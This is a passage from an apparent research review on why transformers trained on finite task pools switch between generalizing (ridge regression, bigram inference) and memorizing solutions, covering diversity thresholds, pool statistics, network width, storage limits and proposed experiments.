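$$(E_{\text{copy}} + \mu)\,E_{\text{mem}} + \alpha\,\|a\|^2\|d\|^2.$$

The last term penalizes having both $a$ and $d$. Because $\mu$ is positive, perfect copying still leaves some loss, while perfect memorizing leaves none. Memorizing is slower to learn because the vector $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ has 20. In simulations, copying appears first and then fades, but it persists if $\mu = 0$. In the real task, copying is at a disadvantage because the two images of a character differ. When Singh and colleagues made the images identical, copying persisted, as the model predicts.

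Only some of this applies to the other tasks. In the Markov networks, the two circuits share the first layer's attention to the previous state, and the second layer changes. There is also less reason to think that memorizing helps generalization begin. An induction head forms even when every sequence comes from a new chain, and a regression transformer learns ridge regression even from unlimited tasks, although neither setting has a pool to memorize.

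Even so, the classification result weakens the contrast between separate algorithms and one changing function. Behavioural tests show two strategies and the layer swaps show one mechanism with a changing input, and both results are correct.

### Transience without circuits

Turnbull and Simon distinguish their account from explanations based on competing circuits and from those that combine a generalizing and a memorizing solution. Their fixed-feature models show transience without forming circuits, so competition between circuits can't be necessary for transience in general.

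Competition between separate algorithms could still be the cause in transformers, because a mechanism that is sufficient in fixed-feature models need not be the one that operates there. The fixed-feature models need far more data to memorize than transformers of comparable size, and their lowest error on new tasks stays well above that of ridge regression. There is no kernel analysis for Markov chains, whereas Gibson and colleagues changed which solution a network reached by slowing one part of the induction head.

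Given the kernel result, generalization followed by memorization is no longer enough to support the claim that two mechanisms compete. That claim now requires evidence from inside the network, and the best such evidence comes from Markov chain and classification tasks. In regression, where the kernel theory applies, the evidence for two algorithms comes mainly from the network's outputs.

### Tests that would separate the views

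One test is whether a regression transformer at its best point matches ridge or falls short of it. With 16 examples in 8 dimensions, ridge shrinks its estimates on new tasks by a few percent on average, compared with 36 percent for the degree-three part of dMMSE.

Some transformers trained by Panwar and colleagues and by Carroll and colleagues came close to ridge at their best. The truncation account therefore fits these runs only in a looser form, in which transformers learn the rest of ridge before the pool's higher statistics. Pools of 16 to 64 tasks would be a better test, because Panwar and colleagues' networks fell short of ridge at those sizes. A network that has only the low-degree terms should give estimates that are too small in every direction, while one that mixes ridge with dMMSE should give estimates that lean toward particular pool tasks.

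The loss curves allow another test. Suppose a network's prediction is $w$ times dMMSE's plus $1-w$ times ridge's, with the same $w$ for every context. On pool tasks dMMSE is the posterior mean, so the network's extra loss there is $(1-w)^2$ times the gap between ridge and dMMSE. On new tasks ridge is the posterior mean, and the extra loss is $w^2$ times the gap. Write $A$ and $B$ for these two fractions. A fixed mixture requires

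$$\sqrt{A} + \sqrt{B} = 1.$$

Panwar and colleagues' network with 256 tasks ended roughly halfway between ridge and dMMSE on new tasks, so $B$ is about 0.5 and $w$ about 0.71. If the network was a fixed mixture, $A$ should be about 0.09, meaning it had closed 91 percent of the gap on pool tasks. A value of $\sqrt{A} + \sqrt{B}$ below 1 would suggest weights that adapt to the context. A value of $B$ above 1 would rule out any fixed mixture, but a function that gains one term at a time can overshoot this way, as the line plus cubic term did in the pool of two tasks.

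Neither test can show how a network produces its outputs, so interventions during the handover are also needed. In a Markov network, one could disable the second layer's matching when the fitted weights are about equal. The remaining predictions should look like bigram retrieval if two mechanisms are working side by side, but should match neither algorithm well if a single mechanism is partway through changing. Park and colleagues propose blocking retrieval to see whether bigram inference then appears in smaller pools, but they don't yet know how to block it cleanly.

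For regression, Singh and colleagues' layer exchange may be the most practical option, because it doesn't require identifying the circuits first. One would combine layers from a network's ridge-like phase with layers from its dMMSE-like phase. The two solutions would share any layers that work equally well in both phases, and the change would take place in the layers that can't be exchanged.

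## What sets the threshold: the number of tasks, their statistics, or the size of the network

Researchers usually state the diversity threshold as a number of tasks, but the number varies widely. It is 64 chains in the Markov networks of Park and colleagues and more than 16,384 tasks in the larger regression networks of Raventós and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from how each group defines the threshold. The rest is harder to interpret because adding tasks to a pool changes several things at once. A larger pool takes longer to store, has statistics closer to those of the wider distribution, and leaves smaller gaps in the space of tasks.

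### Why a larger pool looks more Gaussian

Turnbull and Simon argue that generalization depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are rather than on how many there are. In a pool of $M$ tasks drawn at random from a Gaussian, the higher-order statistics that a learner needs for memorizing, such as skewness and excess kurtosis, shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. Along any single direction in task space, the size of the excess kurtosis is typically about $\sqrt{24/M}$, which is 0.31 with 256 tasks and 0.04 with 16,384. The pool's mean and covariance approach the Gaussian's at the same rate.

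If this is right, changing a pool's statistics while keeping M fixed should change whether a network generalizes. Turnbull and Simon tested this with a very small pool and a medium-sized one.

### Four tasks in three dimensions

The small pool has four tasks in three dimensions, with a mean of zero and the same spread in every direction. Four is the smallest number that allows this, because $M$ vectors that average to zero span at most $M-1$ dimensions. Up to rotation, the only such pool has its tasks at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. It matches the Gaussian in mean and covariance but is strongly skewed.

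Turnbull and Simon trained a random-feature network on this pool with 96 examples in each context. At about a million contexts, the network began to learn the degree-three term, and its error on new tasks fell close to zero. The error had not risen again when the run ended at about 800 million contexts.

Because the context is long, with $L$ = 96 and $d$ = 3, the degree-three term recovers $96/100$ of a new task on average and leaves about 4 percent of the task's variance unexplained. A predictor that always returned the nearest of the four tasks would leave about 63 percent unexplained, so the network clearly isn't just picking the nearest task.

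This was a single run, and Turnbull and Simon expect the network to memorize the four tasks eventually. The network also can't adapt its features, so it learns the higher-degree terms very slowly. A transformer would probably memorize four tasks almost immediately, since Carroll and colleagues' transformers went straight to dMMSE when the pool was very small. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can find the generalizing solution with very few tasks, but not that a transformer would keep it for long.

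Pool size can affect error on new tasks even when a network has not memorized individual tasks. Turnbull and Simon showed this with a second set of random-feature networks, which they trained in eight dimensions on ordinary random pools of 1 to 1,024 tasks. They stopped each network once it had learned the degree-three term. With up to four tasks, the error on new tasks was close to dMMSE's. It then fell toward ridge's until the pool reached about 64 tasks. The curve resembles a diversity threshold, but the networks had not yet learned the terms needed to memorize individual tasks. The error fell because the pool's mean and covariance converged as the pool grew.

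### Changing the statistics of 256 tasks

The second experiment is closer to the usual set-up. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks, with $d$ = 8, $L$ = 16 and σ² = 0.25. They adjusted every pool so that its mean was zero and its covariance exactly matched the Gaussian's.

One pool was otherwise an ordinary random draw. The other two were symmetric, consisting of 128 vectors and their negatives, which removes skewness and every other odd-order statistic. Turnbull and Simon then moved the vectors numerically to reduce the kurtosis of one symmetric pool and to remove it from the other. The table gives the overall size of each statistic (the square root of the sum of its squared entries):

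| Pool of 256 tasks | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draw | about 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | approaches ridge, then memorizes |
| Symmetric, kurtosis reduced | 0 | 2.4 | approaches ridge, then memorizes later |
| Symmetric, kurtosis removed | 0 | at most 0.002 | approaches ridge and stays there |

All three pools have the same number of tasks, so M alone can't explain the difference. Wurgaft and colleagues' measure of complexity doesn't explain it either. A program can store a symmetric pool by listing half of its tasks, so the compressed file would be smaller and the memorizing predictor simpler. That should make memorization come earlier, but it came later. An account based on loss and complexity would therefore need either a different measure of complexity or a smaller loss gap between ridge and dMMSE on the symmetric pools.

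The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of kurtosis. The ordinary pool has skewness, which the symmetric pools lack, and the procedure that adjusted the kurtosis also suppressed the sixth-order statistics. The fairest comparison is between the two symmetric pools, because both went through the same procedure with different kurtosis targets.

The runs were also fairly short. In 300,000 steps of 64 sequences each, the networks trained on about 19 million sequences, less than a sixth of the data in the original threshold experiment. Even with no kurtosis, the pool is still 256 separate points, and dMMSE has the lowest training loss. Turnbull and Simon's theory predicts that memorization will begin much later, through statistics of even higher order.

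A stricter test of their explanation would compare a network trained on the reduced pool with one trained on 1,300 ordinary tasks with their skewness removed. The reduced pool's kurtosis of 2.4 is about what an ordinary pool of 1,300 tasks would have by chance, so if kurtosis determines when memorization begins, both networks should start to memorize at about the same time.

The threshold seems to depend on how closely the task pool's statistics match those of the distribution it came from. For a Gaussian distribution, this is the same as how Gaussian the pool is, but that can't be the right criterion in general either. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold with tasks from a Laplace distribution, although a Laplace pool keeps its large kurtosis however many tasks it contains.

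### How much of the task space the pool covers

The training tasks in all these pools come from the same distribution as the new tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the training tasks come from only part of the task space.

Their tasks are vectors of length 1 in ten dimensions, so each task is a point on a sphere. They drew training tasks only from a cap of this sphere, up to an angle φ from a chosen pole. At φ = 90° the cap is half the sphere, and at 180° it is the whole sphere. In the main experiment every sequence used a newly drawn task, so there was no finite pool of tasks. They trained the networks on contexts of 50 examples, then tested them on tasks at every distance from the pole.

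With caps smaller than about 120°, the networks did well inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120° upward, they did equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the pole. With noise in the outputs, the change occurred at about 135°.

The threshold angle stayed near 120° when Goddard and colleagues varied the number of dimensions from three upward, and when they used networks of two, three or ten layers. A 120° cap covers 75 percent of the sphere in three dimensions but 94 percent in ten, because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator. The share of the task space covered therefore doesn't set this threshold.

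The threshold angle also varies across tasks. The change came at about 135° when the outputs were class labels. For tasks defined by a small two-layer network, it came at about 135° or 60°, depending on how the researchers drew the parameters. None of the three explanations of transience predicts these values.

A network that generalizes outside the cap loses very little accuracy inside it. Without noise, least squares can recover any task in ten dimensions from ten examples, so information about the cap improves only the first few predictions in a context. Networks trained on narrow caps did use this information and beat least squares on short contexts.

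Early training agrees with the kernel theory of Turnbull and Simon, in which a learner first acquires a predictor that applies the average training task to every context. Goddard and colleagues found that, with a 45° cap, the network at first used only the component of each input that points toward the pole. A predictor that uses the average task would do the same, because the average of the cap points toward the pole.

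Goddard and colleagues also varied both kinds of diversity together, training 480 networks on pools of 4 to 2,048 tasks drawn from caps of different angles. The angle measures how far the region of tasks extends, and the number of tasks measures how densely the pool fills it. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on all new tasks, even those inside the cap. Networks trained on many tasks generalized only within the cap if it was narrow, and everywhere if it was wide. The angle needed to generalize everywhere depended on the number of tasks.

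### How the required number grows with dimension

Lu and colleagues give a theory of how the number of tasks affects generalization in linear attention. The layer has about $d^2$ adjustable weights, and it needs on the order of $d$ examples to identify a task and on the order of $d$ tasks to estimate their covariance. They therefore let the context length and the pool size $M$ grow in proportion to $d$, and the number of training contexts in proportion to $d^2$. In this regime, the difference between the errors on new tasks and pool tasks depends on $M/d$.

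The threshold at $M = d$ is sharp only in the limit of long contexts and plentiful data, where the difference is proportional to $1 - M/d$ below the threshold and zero above it. With contexts of ordinary length, the difference instead shrinks smoothly, roughly as $d/M$ for large pools.

Lu and colleagues also trained small nonlinear transformers with 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. When they plotted the difference against $M/d$, the three curves nearly coincided, and the difference approached zero at a ratio somewhat below 1. This is evidence that the scaling holds beyond linear attention. But the networks were narrow, with $d+1$ numbers per position, and they trained repeatedly on a fixed set of $10d^2$ contexts. At $d$ = 20 and $M$ = 20, they had 200 contexts per task, compared with several thousand per task near the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. A network this narrow, trained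 on so little data, may be unable to store the tasks, however many there are.

The threshold at $M = d$ is therefore the point where the pool covers every direction in task space. Goddard and colleagues cite related evidence from Hill and colleagues, whose transformers could not solve test tasks at right angles to all the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold at thousands of tasks in only eight dimensions. A few dozen tasks already cover every direction in that space, so something else must set that threshold.

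### Wider networks need more tasks

Network size has a large effect on that second kind of threshold. When Park and colleagues widened their transformer from 64 to 256 numbers per position in the Markov task, the smallest pool that led to bigram inference rose from 64 chains to 1,024. They see no reason why a wider network should be worse at bigram inference, so they conclude that the wider network memorizes faster and leaves bigram inference less time to appear.

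The comparison depends on how long each network trains. Park and colleagues gave every network the same total amount of computation, so the wide one trained for far fewer steps. When they instead stopped every network at 10,000 steps, the trend appeared to reverse, and the wider networks did better on new chains. They attribute this to larger networks learning more per step, and suspect the same problem affects an earlier report by Louis Kirsch and colleagues that larger models generalize more readily.

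Neither method isolates width, because equal computation gives narrow networks more steps and equal steps give wide networks more computation. The 16-fold increase is still fairly convincing, because a lack of training time is unlikely to explain why the wide network skipped bigram inference on pools of 64 to 512 chains. The wide network has about 16 times as many weights, so it trained for roughly 6,700 steps, but the original network needed only about 600 to reach bigram inference.

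Regression shows a similar effect. The small network of Raventós and colleagues had roughly one eighth as many weights as their base network, and its threshold was one eighth as high. In both tasks, then, the threshold was roughly proportional to the number of weights. These are only two comparisons, with pool sizes measured in powers of two, and the rule fails for networks of different shapes. The two-layer network of Carroll and colleagues has 2.65 million weights, compared with roughly 1.6 million in the base network, yet it ended close to ridge regression with only 362 tasks. Differences in the criterion and training schedule may explain some of this.

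Panwar and colleagues found that larger regression networks forgot more when the pool had $2^8$ to $2^{11}$ tasks, but they saw no clear trend for smaller pools. One likely reason is that even a small network can memorize a small pool by the end of training, so a larger network has little more to forget.

Network size doesn't affect every threshold in this way. The angle that Goddard and colleagues measured was the same for two layers as for ten. They were testing whether a method extends beyond the training region, and having more room to store tasks doesn't obviously help or hurt with that.

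### Chains with only two states

The threshold should also depend on how hard each task is to store. When Park and colleagues reduced the number of states from 10 to 2, bigram inference almost never became dominant, even with 2,048 chains. A two-state chain has only two free parameters, and they conclude that the network can easily store chains this simple.

However, memorizing so many simple chains hardly differs from generalizing. Each chain is a point in a unit square whose axes are its two switching probabilities. With 2,048 random points in the square, a new chain typically lies within about 0.01 of a stored one. A context of 400 states determines each probability only to within about 0.035, so bigram retrieval averages over several stored chains close to the true one. Its predictions are then almost the same as bigram inference's, for both new and stored chains.

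A network can therefore be on the memorizing side of the boundary and still do well on new tasks. With 10 states, a network on that side does poorly on new tasks, because even the nearest stored chain is a bad match.

This result is also hard to explain as a tradeoff between loss and complexity. If the two algorithms have almost the same loss, the transformer should implement the one that doesn't need to store 2,048 chains. Either storing simple chains adds much less complexity for a transformer than one would expect from their number, or tests based on predictions can't reliably distinguish two algorithms whose predictions are so similar.

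### What the explanations say about size and statistics

In the balance of loss and complexity, a wider network has a smaller penalty for complex solutions, so memorization takes over at larger M. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted this penalty to their networks and found that it falls exponentially as the feedforward blocks get wider. The account predicts the direction of the effect, but its size comes from the fit, so the formula could not have predicted the 16-fold increase in advance.

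In the race account, width affects the threshold by changing how fast the circuits form. If a wider network memorizes chains faster, the pool must be larger for the induction head to form first. Supplying the chain's identity, which also speeds up memorization, raised the threshold too. But extra width probably speeds up the induction head as well, so the threshold depends on which of the two speeds up more. The results of Park and colleagues suggest that memorization does, though the race account doesn't explain why.

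The kernel theory predicts that removing kurtosis delays memorization, which neither of the other accounts does without further assumptions. But a kernel behaves like a network of infinite width, so the theory doesn't explain why the threshold would rise as a transformer gets wider. Any such effect would have to come from features that adapt during training, which the theory leaves out.

The accounts can be combined. The pool's higher-order statistics may determine how strong a signal the training data provide for memorization, and the network's size may determine how quickly it learns from that signal. A wide network with a weak signal could then have the same threshold as a narrow network with a strong one. Repeating the kurtosis experiment at several widths would test this.

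### Why the boundary is sharp for chains and gradual for regression

In the Markov task, the error on new chains drops abruptly once the pool exceeds about 64 chains. In regression, the error at the end of training changes gradually over a wide range of pool sizes. The published accounts don't explain this difference, but their results suggest an explanation.

The contrast between the two tasks arises partly because their boundaries separate different things. On one side of the sharp boundary in the Markov task, networks move from unigrams to bigram inference, and on the other they move to unigram retrieval. Regression has no unigram stage, and its threshold separates the generalizing predictor from the memorizing one. The matching boundary in the Markov task lies between bigram inference and bigram retrieval. Networks cross that boundary slowly, over most of the training run, so the tasks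 contrast much less when matching boundaries are compared.

The sharp boundary probably comes from the induction head, which forms suddenly or, if the network memorizes the tasks first, not at all. In regression, a network can instead start with a crude estimate of the task and improve it gradually, lowering the loss with each small step. This is consistent with the partial generalization that Panwar and colleagues saw with small task pools.

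Goddard and colleagues report that the loss in regression also stays flat for many steps before it falls, so sudden learning alone is not enough to produce a sharp boundary. Sudden learning makes the boundary sharp only if memorization can get ahead of the other solution during the flat period and prevent it from forming.

Limited data may also partly explain why the boundary in regression is gradual. Raventós and colleagues expect it to become sudden with unlimited sequences per task, and in Lu and colleagues' theory, a smooth curve develops a sharp corner as contexts and data grow.

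One variant of the Markov task could help distinguish these possibilities. Park and colleagues changed the input so that each item includes the latest transition as well as the current state. The network can then count bigrams without building an induction head, and the unigram retrieval phase disappears. If the induction head makes the boundary sharp, the error on new chains in this variant should change gradually with M, as it does in regression.

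## Whether generalization above the threshold lasts

Networks trained on large enough pools were still generalizing when training stopped, and researchers disagree about what would have happened with more training. The memorizing predictor has a lower training loss for every finite pool, so a network that can store the pool could always lower its loss by switching to that predictor. Raventós and colleagues argue that networks above the threshold learn differently from those below it and keep approaching ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that networks above the threshold also switch, but later. Gibson and colleagues expect a network to keep generalizing only if the pool is too large for it to store.

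### Quadrupling the training time

Raventós and colleagues tested whether their networks trained on large task pools generalized only because training had stopped too early. They trained their small network for 500,000 steps and again for 2 million, with 512 sequences per step. The longer run used about a billion sequences, or 250,000 per task with a pool of 4,096. The threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, near $2^{11.5}$. For each pool size, the distance from ridge regression followed a similar course in both runs. Above the threshold, the networks learned much like one trained on unlimited tasks and ended about as close to ridge regression.

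Their second argument is based on a break in the $M^{0.47}$ trend for when a network comes closest to ridge. If that trend had continued, a network with 4,096 tasks would have started moving away from ridge only about twice as late as one with 1,024. Instead, networks with more than 1,024 tasks were still getting closer to ridge after 2 million steps.

However, a network whose distance from ridge falls until the end of a run might still move away with more training. The distance also fell throughout the run with 2,048 tasks, which is below the threshold, where networks trained on more data end up farther from ridge. The learning rate may explain why the distance didn't rise in that run. In both runs, the rate rose for 250,000 steps and then fell to zero, so the weights hardly changed near the end. A falling rate also reduces random fluctuations in the weights, which could by itself bring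 the predictions closer to ridge. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion rests on finite runs with a decaying learning rate.

Raventós and colleagues also found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowers the threshold. This suggests one way generalization could be permanent. If dMMSE needs larger weights than ridge, the extra penalty could exceed dMMSE's small advantage in loss on a large pool. Ridge would then be the better solution even with unlimited training. The main experiments had no weight decay, but they suggest that training itself may have a similar effect.

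### A formula for the time of the switch

Wurgaft and colleagues can calculate when a network should switch. In their formula, the memorizing and generalizing predictors have equal weight when the log-odds are zero. Solving for the number of steps gives

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta\ell(M)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

A larger pool makes the memorizing predictor more complex, which increases the numerator. It also brings the two losses closer together, which shrinks the denominator. The exponent is greater than 1 because later steps provide less evidence than earlier ones. The time to the switch therefore grows faster than linearly with M.

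For very large pools, the growth is roughly a power law. The memorizing predictor averages over M random draws, so its mean squared difference from the generalizing predictor shrinks as $1/M$. Its compressed file grows in proportion to M. Together these give

$$N^* \propto M^{(1+\beta)/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.5, the time would grow as $M^3$. A network that switched after 40,000 steps would then take 320,000 with twice as many tasks, and 40 million with ten times as many.

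With these invented exponents, researchers who trained every network for the same time would find an apparent threshold, and training four times as long would raise it by only about 60 percent. Raventós and colleagues located their threshold between pool sizes a factor of two apart, so they could have missed a shift that small. Their long runs are therefore weaker evidence against postponement than they appear.

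Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on the urn task, counting a network as having switched when its relative distance reached 0.5. The measured switching times grew faster than in proportion to M and mostly followed the prediction, except at the last two points, where the networks moved toward memorizing more slowly than predicted.

The learning rate for these networks decreased gradually, because runs with a constant rate often levelled off before they had fully memorized. Wurgaft and colleagues loosely compare this to Stuart Geman and Donald Geman's result that slow cooling helps a random search settle at the lowest point. But the benefit of lowering the rate seemed to wear off, and longer runs could still level off under a schedule that worked in a short one. The formula is therefore least reliable for late switches, which are the ones in dispute.

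For ideal predictors, the formula gives a finite time for every finite pool, because the loss gap is never exactly zero. Wurgaft and colleagues note that the time can approach infinity as the gap becomes very small, in which case generalization would persist however long training lasts. The time could also be infinite for a finite pool if the network can only approximate dMMSE and its best approximation has no lower loss than ridge, because the training data would then never favour memorizing.

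The result also depends on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the evidence from successive steps adds up without limit. If $\alpha$ were greater than 1, the total would level off, and a large enough complexity penalty could keep the network generalizing permanently.

### Moving closer to both predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues also directly dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim. They trained regression networks for 100,000 steps with $d$ = 8 and $L$ = 32. With 64 tasks, the distance from ridge fell and then rose. With 256 and 512 tasks, the distance from ridge fell throughout, but the distance from dMMSE fell faster, so the relative distance kept rising toward the memorizing end.

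Suppose, for example, that ridge and dMMSE are 0.40 apart, and that a network's distance from ridge falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while its distance from dMMSE falls from 0.50 to 0.38. Its relative distance rises from 0.25 to 0.28. If the network had only been losing errors unrelated to the pool as it approached ridge, its relative distance would have dropped to 0.19. A network can thus get closer to ridge while also drifting toward dMMSE, and the distance from ridge alone would not reveal the drift.

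The two sets of results are compatible, although Wurgaft and colleagues call this a refutation. Both groups find that the distance from ridge regression keeps falling. Pools of 256 and 512 tasks are also well below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in their small network, and below it they too would expect memorization with more training. The networks differ, so the threshold may not apply to both. But Wurgaft and colleagues show only that generalization lasted for 100,000 steps with these pools, not that more data would move the networks toward ridge regression.

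The drift may also stop before the network memorizes, since the relative distance often levels off early when the learning rate is constant. A network can move toward dMMSE while it still appears to be improving on new tasks, but the results do not show where that movement ends.

### A limit on stored chains

Gibson and colleagues estimated a storage limit for the Markov task. They measured the time from the sudden appearance of bigram inference until the network's training loss fell below that of bigram inference itself. They take the lower loss as a sign that the network has memorized something about the pool. They trained four networks per pool size and fitted the median times with a curve that, apart from a linear term, is proportional to

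$$\frac{1}{(M_2 - M)^{2}}, \qquad M_2 \approx 7{,}000.$$

The fit implies that the generalizing phase never ends above a limit of 7,000 chains. Below that limit, the phase lasts about four times as long each time the distance to the limit halves. This limit is separate from the threshold near 94 chains, where the induction head starts to form before the network memorizes.

It is hard to infer such a limit from runs below it. The table compares a phase length that goes to infinity at 7,000 chains with one that grows exponentially and has no limit. Both are illustrations rather than measured data, scaled to give the same length at 500 and 4,000 chains:

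| Chains in the pool | Limit at 7,000 | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 4,000 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 6,000 | 42 | 11 |
| 6,900 | 4,200 | 17 |
| 10,000 | never ends | 66 |

Up to 4,000 chains, the curves differ by at most about 15 percent, which would be hard to detect with four networks per pool size. They separate clearly only near the limit, where the runs would have to be longest. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is hard to detect, because the loss keeps declining slowly and a network might still memorize later.

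They therefore made a second estimate by counting memorized chains. A chain counts as memorized if the network's loss on its sequences is at least 0.001 lower than that of bigram inference. They chose this margin because networks trained on unlimited chains, which cannot have stored any particular pool, show differences of about that size. The memorized share of the pool rises along an S-shaped curve during training, and they fitted this curve to estimate the final share. When the pool has more than about 256 chains, the networks memorize only part of it. The final share falls as the pool grows, and a straight-line extrapolation reaches zero near 5,000 chains.

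Gibson and colleagues consider the two estimates consistent, and the estimates are close for extrapolations of this kind. But they lead to different predictions between 5,000 and 7,000 chains. For example, a network trained on 6,000 chains would never memorize any of them according to the straight line, but would eventually memorize some according to the fitted times.

A simple storage limit also wouldn't make the share reach zero. A network with room for 1,000 chains could store a fifth of a pool of 5,000. For the share to reach zero, the network must store fewer chains as the pool grows. That could happen if the chains interfere with one another, or if each appears too rarely for the network to learn it, but a straight line through the data doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

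### What sets the storage limit

To find the source of the limit, Gibson and colleagues used their small model of the memorizing circuit. It has an encoder for pairs of states, an averaging step that produces the task vector, and a decoder, but no induction head. For each design of the model, they searched for the largest pool on which its training loss fell below that of bigram inference within 400,000 steps.

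| Change to the model | Effect on the largest pool |
|---|---|
| Encoder with two hidden layers instead of one | almost none |
| Decoder with two hidden layers instead of one | from about 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000 |
| Longer task vector, up to about 100 entries | roughly exponential growth |

The main difficulty therefore seems to be in the decoder, which must convert a task vector into the right transition probabilities. Encoding pairs of states is comparatively easy.

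Results from the small model support the idea of a storage limit but do not confirm the figure of 7,000. The full transformer's decoder has one hidden layer, and the small model's limit with one hidden layer is only about 100 chains. The search also used a fixed number of steps, so it measured what the model could learn in that time rather than everything it could store.

Gibson and colleagues see a parallel in diffusion models. They cite work suggesting that these models also have a size-dependent threshold beyond which even long training does not lead to overfitting.

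### Other reasons for staying near ridge

Storage is one of four explanations Carroll and colleagues consider for why their regression networks stopped moving away from ridge regression once the task pool was large enough, but they reach no firm conclusion.

They take it as certain that, with enough tasks, the best approximation of dMMSE a network of fixed size can achieve would no longer have a lower loss than ridge. The dispute is about whether the observed thresholds are at that limit or far below it. For the limit to explain the threshold in their networks, dMMSE would have to become unachievable at around 256 tasks. Those tasks contain only 2,048 numbers, while the network has 2.65 million weights. Storage therefore seems an unlikely explanation, though this calculation doesn't settle the matter, because the network also has to compare every task with the context. Storage is more plausible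 in the Markov task, where 7,000 chains have 630,000 free parameters. Carroll and colleagues report slightly lower thresholds in smaller networks, so size may have some influence.

The networks trained on 362, 512 and 724 tasks, just above the threshold, performed best on new tasks after 28,300, 34,400 and 39,900 of the 150,000 steps. They still approximated ridge at the end of training, more than 110,000 steps later. This is evidence against the possibility that training was too short for them to switch, since in that case they should still have been approaching their best performance when it stopped. Their loss on new tasks was nearly flat over those later steps, so the exact position of the minimum is uncertain. Networks trained on 1,024 tasks or more performed best within the last 12,000 steps.

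The networks might also lose their ability to change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that learning may slow or stop after a critical period early in training. Networks trained on larger pools turn away from ridge later, and near the threshold this turn roughly coincides with the fall in measured complexity, when many internal weights may be shrinking to zero. Generalization would then last because the network could no longer change by the time it would have switched, even though it had enough capacity to memorize.

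Finally, the Bayesian trade-off between loss and complexity implies that every network eventually switches, but gradient descent may not follow that trade-off. In that case, the end of transience above the threshold would be evidence against the theory and would not need a separate cause.

### Unlimited data and unlimited storage

Turnbull and Simon state that a kernel learner always memorizes eventually, because with unlimited contexts it recovers every part of dMMSE that has a positive eigenvalue. Exact kernel regression stores every training context, so it has no fixed storage limit and can keep using more data.

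A transformer has a fixed number of weights, so this argument doesn't show that it must eventually memorize. Linear attention is the opposite extreme, since it can't represent dMMSE at all. A transformer lies between these cases, and where it lies depends on the size of the pool.

Memorization can take too long to observe, even in learners that must eventually memorize. Turnbull and Simon's random-feature network did not memorize a pool of just four tasks, even with as many as a billion contexts. They also expect the transformer trained on 256 tasks with the kurtosis removed to memorize late, but it was still generalizing when the run ended.

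### Experiments that could settle the question

A finite run can show that a network stops matching ridge regression, but not that it never will. Longer versions of the existing runs would therefore help only if they tested predictions made in advance. For example, researchers could fit Wurgaft and colleagues' formula to small pools, use it to predict the switching time for larger ones, and train for several times that long. If the networks hadn't switched by then, the formula would be wrong for those pools, though the networks might still switch later.

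These runs should keep the learning rate constant after an initial rise, since a rate that decays to zero could stop the drift artificially. They also need a better measure than the distance from ridge. One option is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f - f_{\text{ridge}})(f_{\text{dMMSE}} - f_{\text{ridge}})\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_{\text{dMMSE}} - f_{\text{ridge}})^2\big]},$$

where $f$ is the network's prediction. This is 0 at ridge and 1 at dMMSE, and errors unrelated to the difference between them leave it unchanged. In the earlier example, it rises from 0 to 0.17 while the network gets closer to ridge.

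Researchers could instead avoid the long wait by starting from memorization. They would train a network directly on dMMSE's predictions for a pool above the threshold, then switch to ordinary training on the same pool. If the network kept memorizing and its loss were lower than ridge's, then limited capacity would not explain why ordinary networks stay near ridge. If it returned to ridge, permanent generalization would be much more plausible. If it never learned to imitate dMMSE, the result would be less clear, because the network might have enough capacity but fail to find the solution.

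One could test whether networks lose the ability to change by training a network on unlimited tasks until it matches ridge regression, then switching it to a pool of 64 tasks. A new network easily memorizes a pool that size. If the switched network did not, or took far longer, lost flexibility would be a likely reason for the threshold.

In the Markov task, the most informative pool sizes are between 5,000 and 7,000 chains, where the two estimates of Gibson and colleagues disagree. By their fit, without its linear term, the generalizing phase should last about 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000. Repeating the runs with a deeper decoder would also test the cause, because a limit on the decoder's storage should then appear only at a much larger pool size.
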